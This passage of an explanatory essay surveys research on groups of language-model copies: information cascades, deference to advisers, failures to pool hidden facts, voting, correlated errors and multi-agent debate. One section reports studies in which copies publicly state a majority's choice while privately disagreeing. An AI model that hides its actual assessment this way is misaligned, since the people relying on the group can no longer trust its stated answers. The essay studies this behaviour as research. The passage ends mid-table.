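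In a long cascade, the answers after the second add no evidence, so a hundred unanimous copies still justify odds of only 5/2 that there is a fault. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress how fragile this makes a cascade. If the 101st copy had two clues against a fault, its odds would fall to 5/8, and it should disagree with all the copies before it.

Using a coin to break ties affects how often cascades go wrong. If every copy followed its own clue when the evidence was balanced, two matching answers would mean two matching clues, and only one cascade in five would go wrong. If every copy sided with its predecessor instead, the cascade would start at the first answer and go wrong one time in three.

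None of these copies is deferring in the sense used for the friends at the station, because each adjusts its view exactly as much as the information behind the earlier answers warrants. Testing each copy separately for deference would therefore find nothing wrong, but the copies' answers stop revealing their clues. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a line in which people see the earlier clues themselves. People behave the same way in both cases until a cascade would begin. After that, if the clues are public, contrary ones keep accumulating and can eventually change the group's choice. Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice, which everyone might agree to before knowing their place in the queue. Someone who runs copies of a model can easily do either, by asking each copy for its finding as well as its answer, or by starting several copies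 at once and letting them answer separately.

### How much weight models give to advisers

Real models may not weigh clues as correctly as the copies in that line. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* found that nine models sometimes gave advisers too much weight. Its design was based on laboratory experiments on cascades. In the medical task, the model had to choose between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, which were equally likely beforehand. Its private symptom pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time, as did each adviser's diagnosis. The sources were less reliable in a legal task about acquittal or conviction, and slightly more reliable in an investment task. Each model completed 52 cases of each task three times.

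The weights refer to the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up, and a source that is right with probability *q* should contribute

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

for or against. A weight of 1 means that the model's answers and confidence shift by exactly this amount. With a weight of 0.5 they shift by half as much, as if the source were less reliable than the prompt stated. The last column of the table converts the weight on advisers back into the accuracy that would have justified it.

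| Task | Stated accuracy of every source | Weight on private clue | Weight on advisers | Accuracy that would justify the advisers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

The last column suggests that part of this pattern may arise because the models responded too weakly to the stated accuracies. They treated advisers who were right 55%, 67% and 70% of the time as if the figures were 58%, 61% and 65%. But that can't explain why, in the legal task, the models gave a private clue only about half the weight they gave advisers with the same stated accuracy. This gap is better evidence of deference. It's less clear whether uncertainty caused it, because the three tasks differed in subject as well as accuracy, and models might rely on colleagues more in law than in medicine for some other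 reason. Describing the advisers as humans or as AIs made no difference.

In some cases the private clue and the advice cancelled exactly, as they do for the second copy in the line when its clue disagrees with the first answer. In these cases the models sided with their own clue 61% of the time in the investment task, 54% in the medical task and only 40% in the legal task. In the legal task, then, they tended to follow the advice, a habit that makes more cascades go wrong. The results varied a great deal between models.

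The benchmark of 1 assumes that every adviser has independent evidence. The prompts supported this by giving each adviser's accuracy "in the absence of other information", and the advisers were only lines in a prompt. Among real copies, the assumption can easily fail. Suppose a model in the medical task has a symptom of diverticulitis, and three advisers all say appendicitis. If each adviser has seen separate evidence, the probability of appendicitis is 80%. The measured weights would lead the model to about 73%, which is a little too cautious. But if the advisers are three copies that all read the same scan, they have only one clue between them. That clue cancels the symptom, so the right answer is 50%, and answering 73% would be clear deference.

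### Facts divided among a group

Each clue in these tasks is evidence about the answer on its own, but elsewhere a fact often looks unimportant until someone adds another. Social psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Everyone gets the same set of facts, which favour a wrong option, and each member also gets one or more facts that nobody else has. Members can identify the right option only by combining their unshared facts, and they do not know which of their facts the others lack.

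*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns this into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In one task, four agents must choose whether to evacuate people to West City across a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill. All four know that the hotels in West City have supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream will release water in a minute. A third knows that a supply truck was heading to the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The bridge is about to flood and the tunnel is unusable, so North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the only safe choice.

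A high river alone is only a weak reason to avoid a bridge, so the agent that knows about it still has good grounds to recommend the wrong place. These facts are complements, like the two coins when neither observer can tell whether they match.

HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 of those that GPT-4.1 solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts but at most 20% of the time with one agent's share. They then tested 15 models, each in groups of its own copies. After discussion, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while a single copy with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and about 98% alone with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. How well a model did with all the facts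 was a poor guide to how well it did in a group.

Human groups also fail to pool their facts, so the failure does not depend on identical weights. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%. The model was better than people at using the facts but worse at sharing them in discussion.

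To find out where the pooling failed, Li and colleagues intervened at different points, using 18 of the tasks and two models. The table shows how often the groups were right.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
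| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the copies combined the facts almost perfectly once these were in the open, so the failure was in sharing them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information worked less well, as they still got only 46.7% right on the three original tasks. They got 36.7% when told that others might know different things. Longer discussion did not help much either, as accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and then fell. The benefit of discussion also shrank from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one point with seven, although each group size had its own set of tasks, and most of these sets were small.

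Early agreement seems to have been a major cause of the wrong choices. In the weaker groups, one agent would say something like "I agree—let's choose East Town" before the unshared facts came up, whereas agents in the best groups remarked when a point was new to them and asked what else the others knew. The agents in the weaker groups may not have been deferring to each other, since each copy had already arrived at the wrong option by itself. They had all used the same shared facts, so the others' agreement gave them no new information. Their mistake was to count four conclusions from the same facts as separate evidence and stop looking for more. For the same reason, *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), which studied the shared memory of agent groups, recommends that such a memory not present the number of agents who stated a fact as evidence for it when their sources are not independent.

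Telling one of the four agents to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on these tasks, from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. Instructed dissent can break up a premature agreement, but it can also disrupt copies that were already exchanging facts well.

### Directing the conversation

A more flexible approach is to decide at every turn what the group needs next, as a controller outside the group does in *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). After each message, every agent reports a probability for each option. From these probabilities and the transcript, the controller estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message repeated old facts or added new ones, and whether the group has become confident too early. It then challenges the leading answer, asks for an explanation of a disagreement, asks for a fact that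 nobody has mentioned, or invites an agent that has said little to contribute. The controller assigns challenges and explanations to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average, and requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least.

Before the controller acts, it tries out the possible moves on temporary branches of the conversation and scores the results. It switches moves if its original choice scores worse than the best alternative by more than a threshold computed from earlier discussions. Babu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the original choice will stay within this threshold with a set probability. But the score rewards confidence, agreement and new evidence without checking against the correct answer, so the guarantee covers only how well the controller's moves score, and the group could still be wrong.

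Even so, with 12 models, again in groups of copies, accuracy on HiddenBench rose from 26% when the agents spoke in turn to 83% with the best controller, which followed fixed rules. DeepSeek-v4-Pro went from 43% to 100%. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version of the controller matched or beat agents that had all the facts from the start. This doesn't show that dividing the facts helps, because the agents with all the facts answered without discussion, and the smaller models among them often overlooked something in a single long prompt. Qwen3-4B, for example, got only 37% right with all the facts.

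Babu and colleagues removed the controller's moves one kind at a time. Performance fell most when the controller stopped inviting quiet agents to speak, and least when it stopped asking for explanations of disagreements. This fits the diagnosis of Li and colleagues, whose much simpler procedure of two rounds of exchange and a vote also produced most of the possible gain for GPT-4.1. The controller also remained effective in groups that mixed different models, so its benefit does not depend on the agents being copies.

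### Keeping quiet about answers and about evidence

A copy can hold back its disagreement or its evidence. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tried to measure both. They had groups of five copies of one model act as a hiring panel, in which the better candidate was the one with more positive findings. Every panellist read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary panellist also had one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so its own count favoured the weaker candidate by four to three. Five such panellists together had eight findings for the weaker candidate and eleven for the stronger. In some groups, up to three of the five had enough extra findings to get the answer right alone.

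In each of three rounds, every copy stated a public choice and could reveal one finding. The experimenters also asked each copy the same question in a separate call, promising that nobody on the panel would see the reply. Mansuri and colleagues call it withholding when a copy that had privately disagreed with the majority states the majority's choice in public but still disagrees in private. They call it internalisation when its private answer has changed to the majority's as well.

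A small mathematical model connects these habits to the outcome. Imagine a large group in which almost everyone is wrong. A copy with the right answer faces a wrong majority and, with probability *c*, withholds its view. If it does, it also adopts the majority's view in private with probability *a*. Otherwise it speaks up, and let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement turns wrong answers into right ones. From one round to the next, the number of copies with the right answer is multiplied by

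1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The right answer spreads if this is greater than 1, which requires *c* to be below γ / (γ + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the group can recover if its members withhold less than about 55% of the time. If they never internalise what they say, the group can recover at any withholding rate below 100%.

Across nine models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the further withholding rose above the group's own threshold, the less discussion helped. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a set of medical cases, but was unclear on a fourth test. An instruction to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed reduced withholding, and one that praised team cohesion increased it. When the experimenters made copies always state the majority's choice, discussion had almost no benefit.

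However, forcing copies to state their own view helped only GPT-4o-mini, the one model of the four in this follow-up whose public and private answers had differed. The other three already gave the same answers in public as in private, so something else was limiting them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly shared findings that supported their current choice, so the decisive evidence often stayed hidden. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model and made poorer use of the evidence it saw, but it shared more of the decisive findings and gained more from discussion.

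Switching reasoning off in the same model lowered internalisation and raised the gain from discussion. Mansuri and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes copies less open to a minority that is right. Their measure of internalisation cannot quite establish that, because a copy that privately joins the majority may have been persuaded by findings revealed in the discussion, which would be pooling. The mathematical model also leaves out evidence. It underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority, and those recoveries came when hidden findings were shared in the discussion.

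### What copies should send one another

Agents in HiddenBench can reveal everything they know because the facts fit in a few sentences, but a copy that has read ten thousand pages has to choose what to pass on. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) used groups of agents that all ran the same model to study when sharing only a probability is enough.

In one task, three agents each read a separate sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection report. Their probabilities were enough here, provided that the report counted only once. Each agent's number already includes it, so multiplying the three odds counts it three times. The correct rule for *n* agents is

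joint odds = (product of the agents' odds) / (odds from the shared evidence alone)^(*n* − 1).

Suppose the report is also right 70% of the time, and that it and all the readings point to a fault. Each agent then gives a probability of 0.845. Multiplying their odds gives 0.994, but the correct figure, which counts the shared report only once, is 0.967. Two Qwen models reported their own probabilities so accurately that the formula with this correction recovered the exact answer in all 32 possible combinations of readings. With copies, one can easily measure the shared part by giving an extra copy only the material that all the others have seen and asking for its probability.

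The formula fails when facts matter only in combination. Chu and Shen had one agent read a customer's order and another read the product's specifications, including its connector type. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right verdict in 44 of 60 cases. A final copy of the model was right in all 60 when a fixed rule passed it the specifications themselves.

Asking first can also help. In another task, one agent held a table of service decisions and a second knew which error code had come up. With a small message budget, they got 74 of 100 answers right when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit, and all 100 right when the second agent sent the code and the first replied with the matching entry. Writing the table more compactly removed the difference for tables of up to 64 entries. With 1,024 entries, the whole compact table fitted into a larger message, but the model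 that received it found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases until it had more room to reason.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested the idea behind Collina and colleagues' agreement protocols on language models. They start with a case in which exchanging recommendations gets stuck, much like a cascade. Alice knows two facts, *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob knows *b*₂. Each fact is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the chance that "yes" is the right action is

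1/2 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

Suppose *b*₁ and *b*₃ are +1 and *b*₂ is −1. If Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, Alice begins with 0.70, because the terms that involve Bob's fact average out to zero. Bob works out *b*₁ from this and replies 0.55. Alice can now infer *b*₂, combines this with *b*₃ and gets 0.45, so the right recommendation is "no". If they exchange only recommendations, Alice says "yes", Bob says "yes", and Alice, who has learned nothing about *b*₂, says "yes" again. No matter how long they continue, they repeat the recommendation that *b*₁ suggested, which is wrong in a quarter of cases.

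Shi and colleagues then gave pairs of agents a maze of 36 squares, with half the squares hidden from each, and had them discuss every move over four rounds. They tested four OpenAI models separately, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of moves barely helped GPT-4.1-mini and did not help the others, because the stated probabilities were unreliable. So Shi and colleagues trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each probability using the one the other agent had just sent. After four rounds, the corrected probabilities at least doubled the share of mazes solved, compared with the uncorrected ones.

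Part of that gain had little to do with sharing information. The exit was always at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than this rule, which suggests the agents also made some use of the finer differences between probabilities.

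The agents did worse when they could send everything. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, agents that received each other's full responses solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them alone when it could see the whole map. Sharing everything had worked in HiddenBench, where each agent had only a few plain sentences to add. Half a maze is much harder to describe in words, and even harder to rebuild from someone else's description.

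## Many runs of one model on the same question

Copies that have read different documents can gain by sharing what they found. But people often send several copies the same prompt and attachments, and each copy answers without seeing the others' answers. No copy then has a fact about the world that another lacks. If eight out of ten copies give the same answer, how much more trustworthy is it than a single copy's answer?

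### Whether the copies really disagree

In a draft manuscript, *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Amir Konigsberg argues that agreement and disagreement mean something different among language models than among people. In Aumann's theorem, ideal reasoners can learn from a peer's different probability because it must come from different evidence. Konigsberg gives two reasons why this doesn't carry over to language models.

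A model's outputs are samples rather than reports of beliefs. A model may write that the chance of rain is 70% because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. If it later gives a different answer, it has processed a different text without revising a standing belief.

The other reason is that the copies have no private evidence. When two copies receive the same prompt, their answers differ only because the software drew different tokens at random. Konigsberg calls this pseudo-disagreement. He concludes that an observer can learn something about the model from the difference but nothing about the question, since nothing about the world changed between the two draws. He is equally sceptical of agreement, which he attributes to the models' shared construction.

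Whether a model's outputs express beliefs matters less than it first seems, because they can be evidence either way. Konigsberg compares a model's internal states to a thermometer, which tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold. But a thermometer's reading is still evidence about the temperature, and if the readings fluctuate at random, the average of ten is better evidence than any one of them.

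The point about private evidence is stronger, but it holds only for a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the available information. Suppose five copies are asked whether 8,051 is prime. Four of them try the primes up to 50, find no factor and answer yes. The fifth notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97, and answers no. It has done a computation that the others have not, though it has no extra facts about the world. An ideal reasoner would have known the answer from the start and would learn nothing from the fifth copy, but anyone who has not finished the calculation would learn the answer from it.

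Konigsberg considers the idea that models disagree because their computing resources are limited, and that their disagreement is therefore partly informative. He accepts that this describes something real but treats it as secondary to the models' lack of beliefs. The example suggests that it is not secondary, since the factors settle the question whatever the fifth copy believes, if it believes anything.

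He also concedes that repeated sampling is useful in two ways. It raises the chance that at least one answer is right, which he calls a search strategy, and widely scattered answers are a sign that a question is difficult or unclear. He insists that this scatter is evidence about how the question relates to the training data, not about the world. Yet if a model's answers scatter more when it is wrong, agreement among them is some evidence that the answer is right. Experiments can measure how strong that evidence is.

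The attempts have to be separate. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines a procedure that uses less computation, in which a program repeatedly asks one copy for its current answer as it reasons and stops once the answer no longer changes. Each answer relies on most of the same reasoning as the one before, so a mistake in an early step can make them all wrong. Copies that start from scratch may avoid that mistake.

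### Why voting works

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a popular way to combine separate attempts. They had a model write many chains of reasoning for one question, with enough randomness for the chains to differ, and took the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 chains raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school math problems.

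The gain from voting depends heavily on the kind of question. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared single copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B with a vote among five. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 81% to 99%. If every problem were equally hard and the copies erred independently, a vote among five would be right between 95% and 99.5% of the time, depending on how often the wrong answers matched. So the copies' arithmetic errors must have been largely independent. On questions from professional medicine, accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 79.4%, while independent errors would have brought it to at least 93%, so the copies were mostly making the same mistakes. Presumably a long calculation can go wrong in many ways, whereas a model that has learned something false about a drug will tend to repeat it.

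A vote can succeed even when most copies are wrong, provided that the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Choi and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose there are *K* possible answers, the right one is the most probable, and it leads the runner-up by a margin Δ. If the number of copies *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²).

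This approaches 1 as *N* grows, however small the margin. The bound is very conservative. With three possible answers and a margin of five percentage points, it guarantees nothing until there are more than 1,200 copies, although a vote usually succeeds with far fewer.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, with its other answers scattered. The table shows how often a vote would be right, with a coin toss to break ties, both for these figures and with the two swapped.

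| Copies voting | Right answer 40%, main wrong answer 35% | Right answer 35%, main wrong answer 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99999% | under 0.00001% |

In both columns, a larger vote returns the model's most probable answer more reliably. In the second column that answer is wrong, so adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If a manager distrusts a vote among 1,000 copies and repeats it twenty times, about 19 of the repetitions will return the same wrong answer. This agreement shows only which answer the model gives most often. The manager cannot tell from the counts which column applies, because in both of them one answer gets about 40% of the votes and another about 35%.

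The accuracy of a very large vote over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. They contrast it with coverage, the chance that at least one copy is right, which keeps rising as copies are added. If each copy is right 35% of the time, ten copies will include a right answer in almost 99% of cases. Konigsberg concedes that this kind of search is useful. It is very valuable when a computer can recognise the right answer, as with a formal proof, but of little help to someone who has ten essays and no way to check them.

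In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting does harm. Bahuguna drew at least 64 answers per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions. Compared with a single answer, a vote over 64 lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

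These results are compatible because voting pushes the chance of success on each question toward 0 or 1. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often, a large vote lowers its accuracy on that question by 20 percentage points. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and no other answer as often, a large vote raises its accuracy by up to 60 points. Voting can therefore lower accuracy slightly on many questions while raising it a lot on a few. Both models did little better than guessing on these questions, and voting would hurt a stronger model on fewer of them.

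### Jurors who have seen the same evidence

The classical argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors' votes are independent once the truth is fixed, a majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right. Copies of a model cost little to run, so if a model answers most questions of some kind correctly, a vote among many copies would seem almost certain to get each one right.

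In Condorcet's jury model, each vote depends directly on the truth, as if every juror had made a separate observation. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) assumes instead that the truth influences the evidence and the evidence influences the votes, which are independent only once the evidence is fixed. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, the same hair will mislead every juror, and adding more jurors will not help.

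Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors have voted for acquittal. You would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the ten votes would give you no reason to change your prediction about the eleventh.

Dietrich and List imagine an ideal reader who gives a verdict on each body of evidence but can be wrong if the evidence is misleading. They assume that each juror reaches the same verdict as the ideal reader with a probability greater than one half, and prove that as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match that verdict. Since adding jurors corrects misreadings of the evidence but doesn't improve the evidence, the chance that the majority is correct approaches *q*, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

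The same cap applies to a unanimous verdict. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror matches the ideal verdict with probability *p*. If *q* is the same for guilty and innocent defendants, then *n* unanimous votes for conviction justify odds of guilt of

(*qLⁿ* + 1 − *q*) / ((1 − *q*)*Lⁿ* + *q*), where *L* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.7, one vote for conviction makes guilt 66% probable, three make it 84% and twelve make it 90%. Ten million votes would still leave it at 90%, so a court that required 95% could never convict. If twelve jurors instead had separate evidence and were each right 66% of the time, their unanimous vote would make guilt more than 99.9% probable.

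For copies of a model, the cap can be higher or lower than this. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the evidence is never misleading and *q* is 1. But the theorem also assumes that, for every body of evidence, each juror is more likely than not to read it correctly. Copies do not satisfy this assumption, because the same weights can lead most of them to the same misreading, as happens when the most common answer is wrong. A large vote among copies then matches the model's usual reading of the evidence, which may differ from the ideal one. The cap is the chance that the usual reading is right.

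### When a second opinion adds nothing

Philosophers have asked a similar question about experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and warns against simply counting heads. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, he argues, then a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. More precisely, B's agreement with A on a claim H adds nothing when

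P(B agrees | A asserts H, and H is true) = P(B agrees | A asserts H, and H is false).

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. He thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey argued in a 2013 chapter on belief dependence that people who rely on an expert may still watch for signs of error and have their own reasons for trusting that expert. Their agreement can then be some evidence for the expert's view, because they might have withheld it.

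Lackey's reply does not apply to copies that never see one another, since they can neither follow another copy nor decline to. But Goldman's condition still applies to them. If the software removed all randomness, the probability that the second copy repeats the first would be 1 whether the first was right or wrong, so the repetition would add nothing.

With random sampling, a second copy's answer usually adds a little evidence. Suppose each copy of a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a 10% chance on the rest. A single answer is then right 66% of the time. A second copy will match the first 86% of the time if the first is right and 74% of the time if it is wrong, so their agreement raises the probability of a right answer only from 66% to 69.5%. Even a hundred unanimous copies would raise it only to 70%, because unanimity is as likely on questions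 the model usually gets wrong as on those it usually gets right.

### How many independent opinions the copies are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information overlapping opinions contain. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The effective number of voters comes from comparing averages. The average of *n* independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. A correlation of *r* between the errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent errors. A hundred voters with *r* = 0.3 count as about 3.3 independent voters. Adding more voters can never raise the effective number above 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3 here.

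Given the correlations in the Fermi estimation study described earlier, an unlimited number of copies would be worth 1.1 to 1.4 independent estimates, and an unlimited number of different models would be worth 1.7 to 2.7. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for judgements, estimating that nine judges from seven model families are worth about two independent ones.

Bay and Yearick stress that the formula describes how precisely a set of answers measures a model's accuracy, not whether a vote will choose the right answer. Separate samples on the same question are close to independent. The correlation appears across many questions, because some are hard for every copy and others are easy for all. In the example with 10,000 copies, the samples are fully independent, yet the vote is almost certainly wrong if the model's most probable answer is wrong. The number of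 effective voters therefore cannot replace a test of how often the model's most probable answers are right.

### Confident errors that copies share

Ding (2026) ran such a test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using data from 53 students on a graduate course. The students wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each assigned question, for a total of 265,000. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these cases.

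Many of these errors recurred under different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 found that at least 80% of its answers matched and at most 30% were right. Usually only two or three students tested each question, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. But Ding found much the same in a small check of Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers matched, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those.

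Agreement was still some evidence of accuracy. In all twelve of Ding's comparisons, the majority answer was more likely to be correct on questions with more agreement, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. This counts against Konigsberg's claim that differences between runs give no information about the question. But agreement was a poor guide to accuracy for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where the correlation was 0.20.

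Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding rearranged the options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every arrangement for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose option D unusually rarely, whatever it contained. Someone who sends a multiple-choice question to several copies can therefore learn more by giving each copy the options in a different order.

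Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used simulations to test whether copies agree on wrong answers simply because each separately favors the same one. For each question, they estimated how often a model gave each answer, then simulated copies that each drew an answer independently from those frequencies. In Ding's data, the simulated copies reproduced between 81% and 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA, and between 59% and 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The remainder may reflect the students' different prompts, because when Zhang and colleagues gave five other models one fixed prompt each, independent draws accounted for essentially all of the agreement.

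One might hope that more careful reasoning would break up these errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of the model Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. The weights are the same in both modes, so nothing else about the model differs. He drew eight answers to each question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. If *n* answers are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, this chance is

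Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where the sum covers all the wrong answers. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on a set of mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA. The increase remained when Althoubi looked only at questions that gave the model trouble in both modes.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer, cutting the share of questions on which most of the eight answers were wrong from 37% to 14%. On the mathematics problems, the two effects roughly cancelled, and with or without reasoning, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between a single copy's accuracy and a perfect score. Similarly, copies of the stronger model in Beaumaster and Schrater's study were wrong less often but shared more of their errors. As models improve, disagreement among copies may therefore become a less reliable sign of the errors that remain.

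Giving more weight to confident copies does not solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, such as the probability of the final answer or the length of the reasoning. None was reliably better than a plain vote in 280 combinations of method, model and test. The weighted and plain votes nearly always gave the same answer, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, final answers with a higher probability were more likely to be wrong.

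Asking the same model to reconsider the winning answer is not a safe check either. Chang and Chang (2026) point out in *TRACE* that when a model checks itself, its new text comes from nearly the same probabilities as the old, so its approval may reflect its own habits rather than the facts. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines procedures that replace the majority answer after further reasoning or a check by a program. These replacements correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, and overall accuracy shows only the net effect. A different model could improve on a weaker model's vote, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

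## Debate among copies, with and without names

In multi-agent debate, several copies answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After one or more such rounds, a vote decides the final answer. Copies that only vote never read one another's reasoning, so if four call 8,051 prime and a fifth has found its factors, the wrong answer wins. In a debate, the fifth copy could convince the others, but it could also read their answers and give up its own correct one.

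### Debate compared with voting

Choi and colleagues also made the copies debate in the same experiments that showed how much voting helps on arithmetic. Groups of five copies took seven tests: arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two tests of common sense, and one on judging which of two chatbot replies was better. In the main form of debate, every copy read all five answers from the previous round, including its own. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven tests.

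| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five copies, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds of debate, then a vote | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With both models, the copies did best when they voted without talking, and did worse the longer they debated. After five rounds, the Qwen copies were less accurate than a single copy.

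For Qwen, though, the whole gap between the vote and the two-round debate comes from arithmetic. The vote got 99% of the arithmetic problems right, and the debate got 76%. On the other six tests combined, the debate scored slightly higher, at 73.4% to 73.2%. Llama's deficit was more general, with its debates scoring below the vote on five of the seven tests.

Both models are small and date from 2024. When three copies of the larger GPT-4 were checked on four of the tests, one round of debate scored within a percentage point of a plain vote on each. Debate still takes more computation, because each copy has to read and write much more text.

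Earlier studies had reported that debate beats voting. Choi and colleagues trace part of that advantage to the software that picked out each copy's final answer. On school mathematics, debate scored 75% and voting 67% with the method from one earlier study. When every copy had to write its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%. The older method had evidently missed many right answers, more of them before the debate than after it.

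### What happens when copies count answers

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues treat a copy's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A copy with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. Whenever the copy reads an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's count.

Suppose five copies all start with counts of 3 and 2. Each copy answers, then reads all five answers. If *k* of them are right, every copy's belief in the right answer becomes (3 + *k*)/10.

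| Right answers among the five | Chance of this | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
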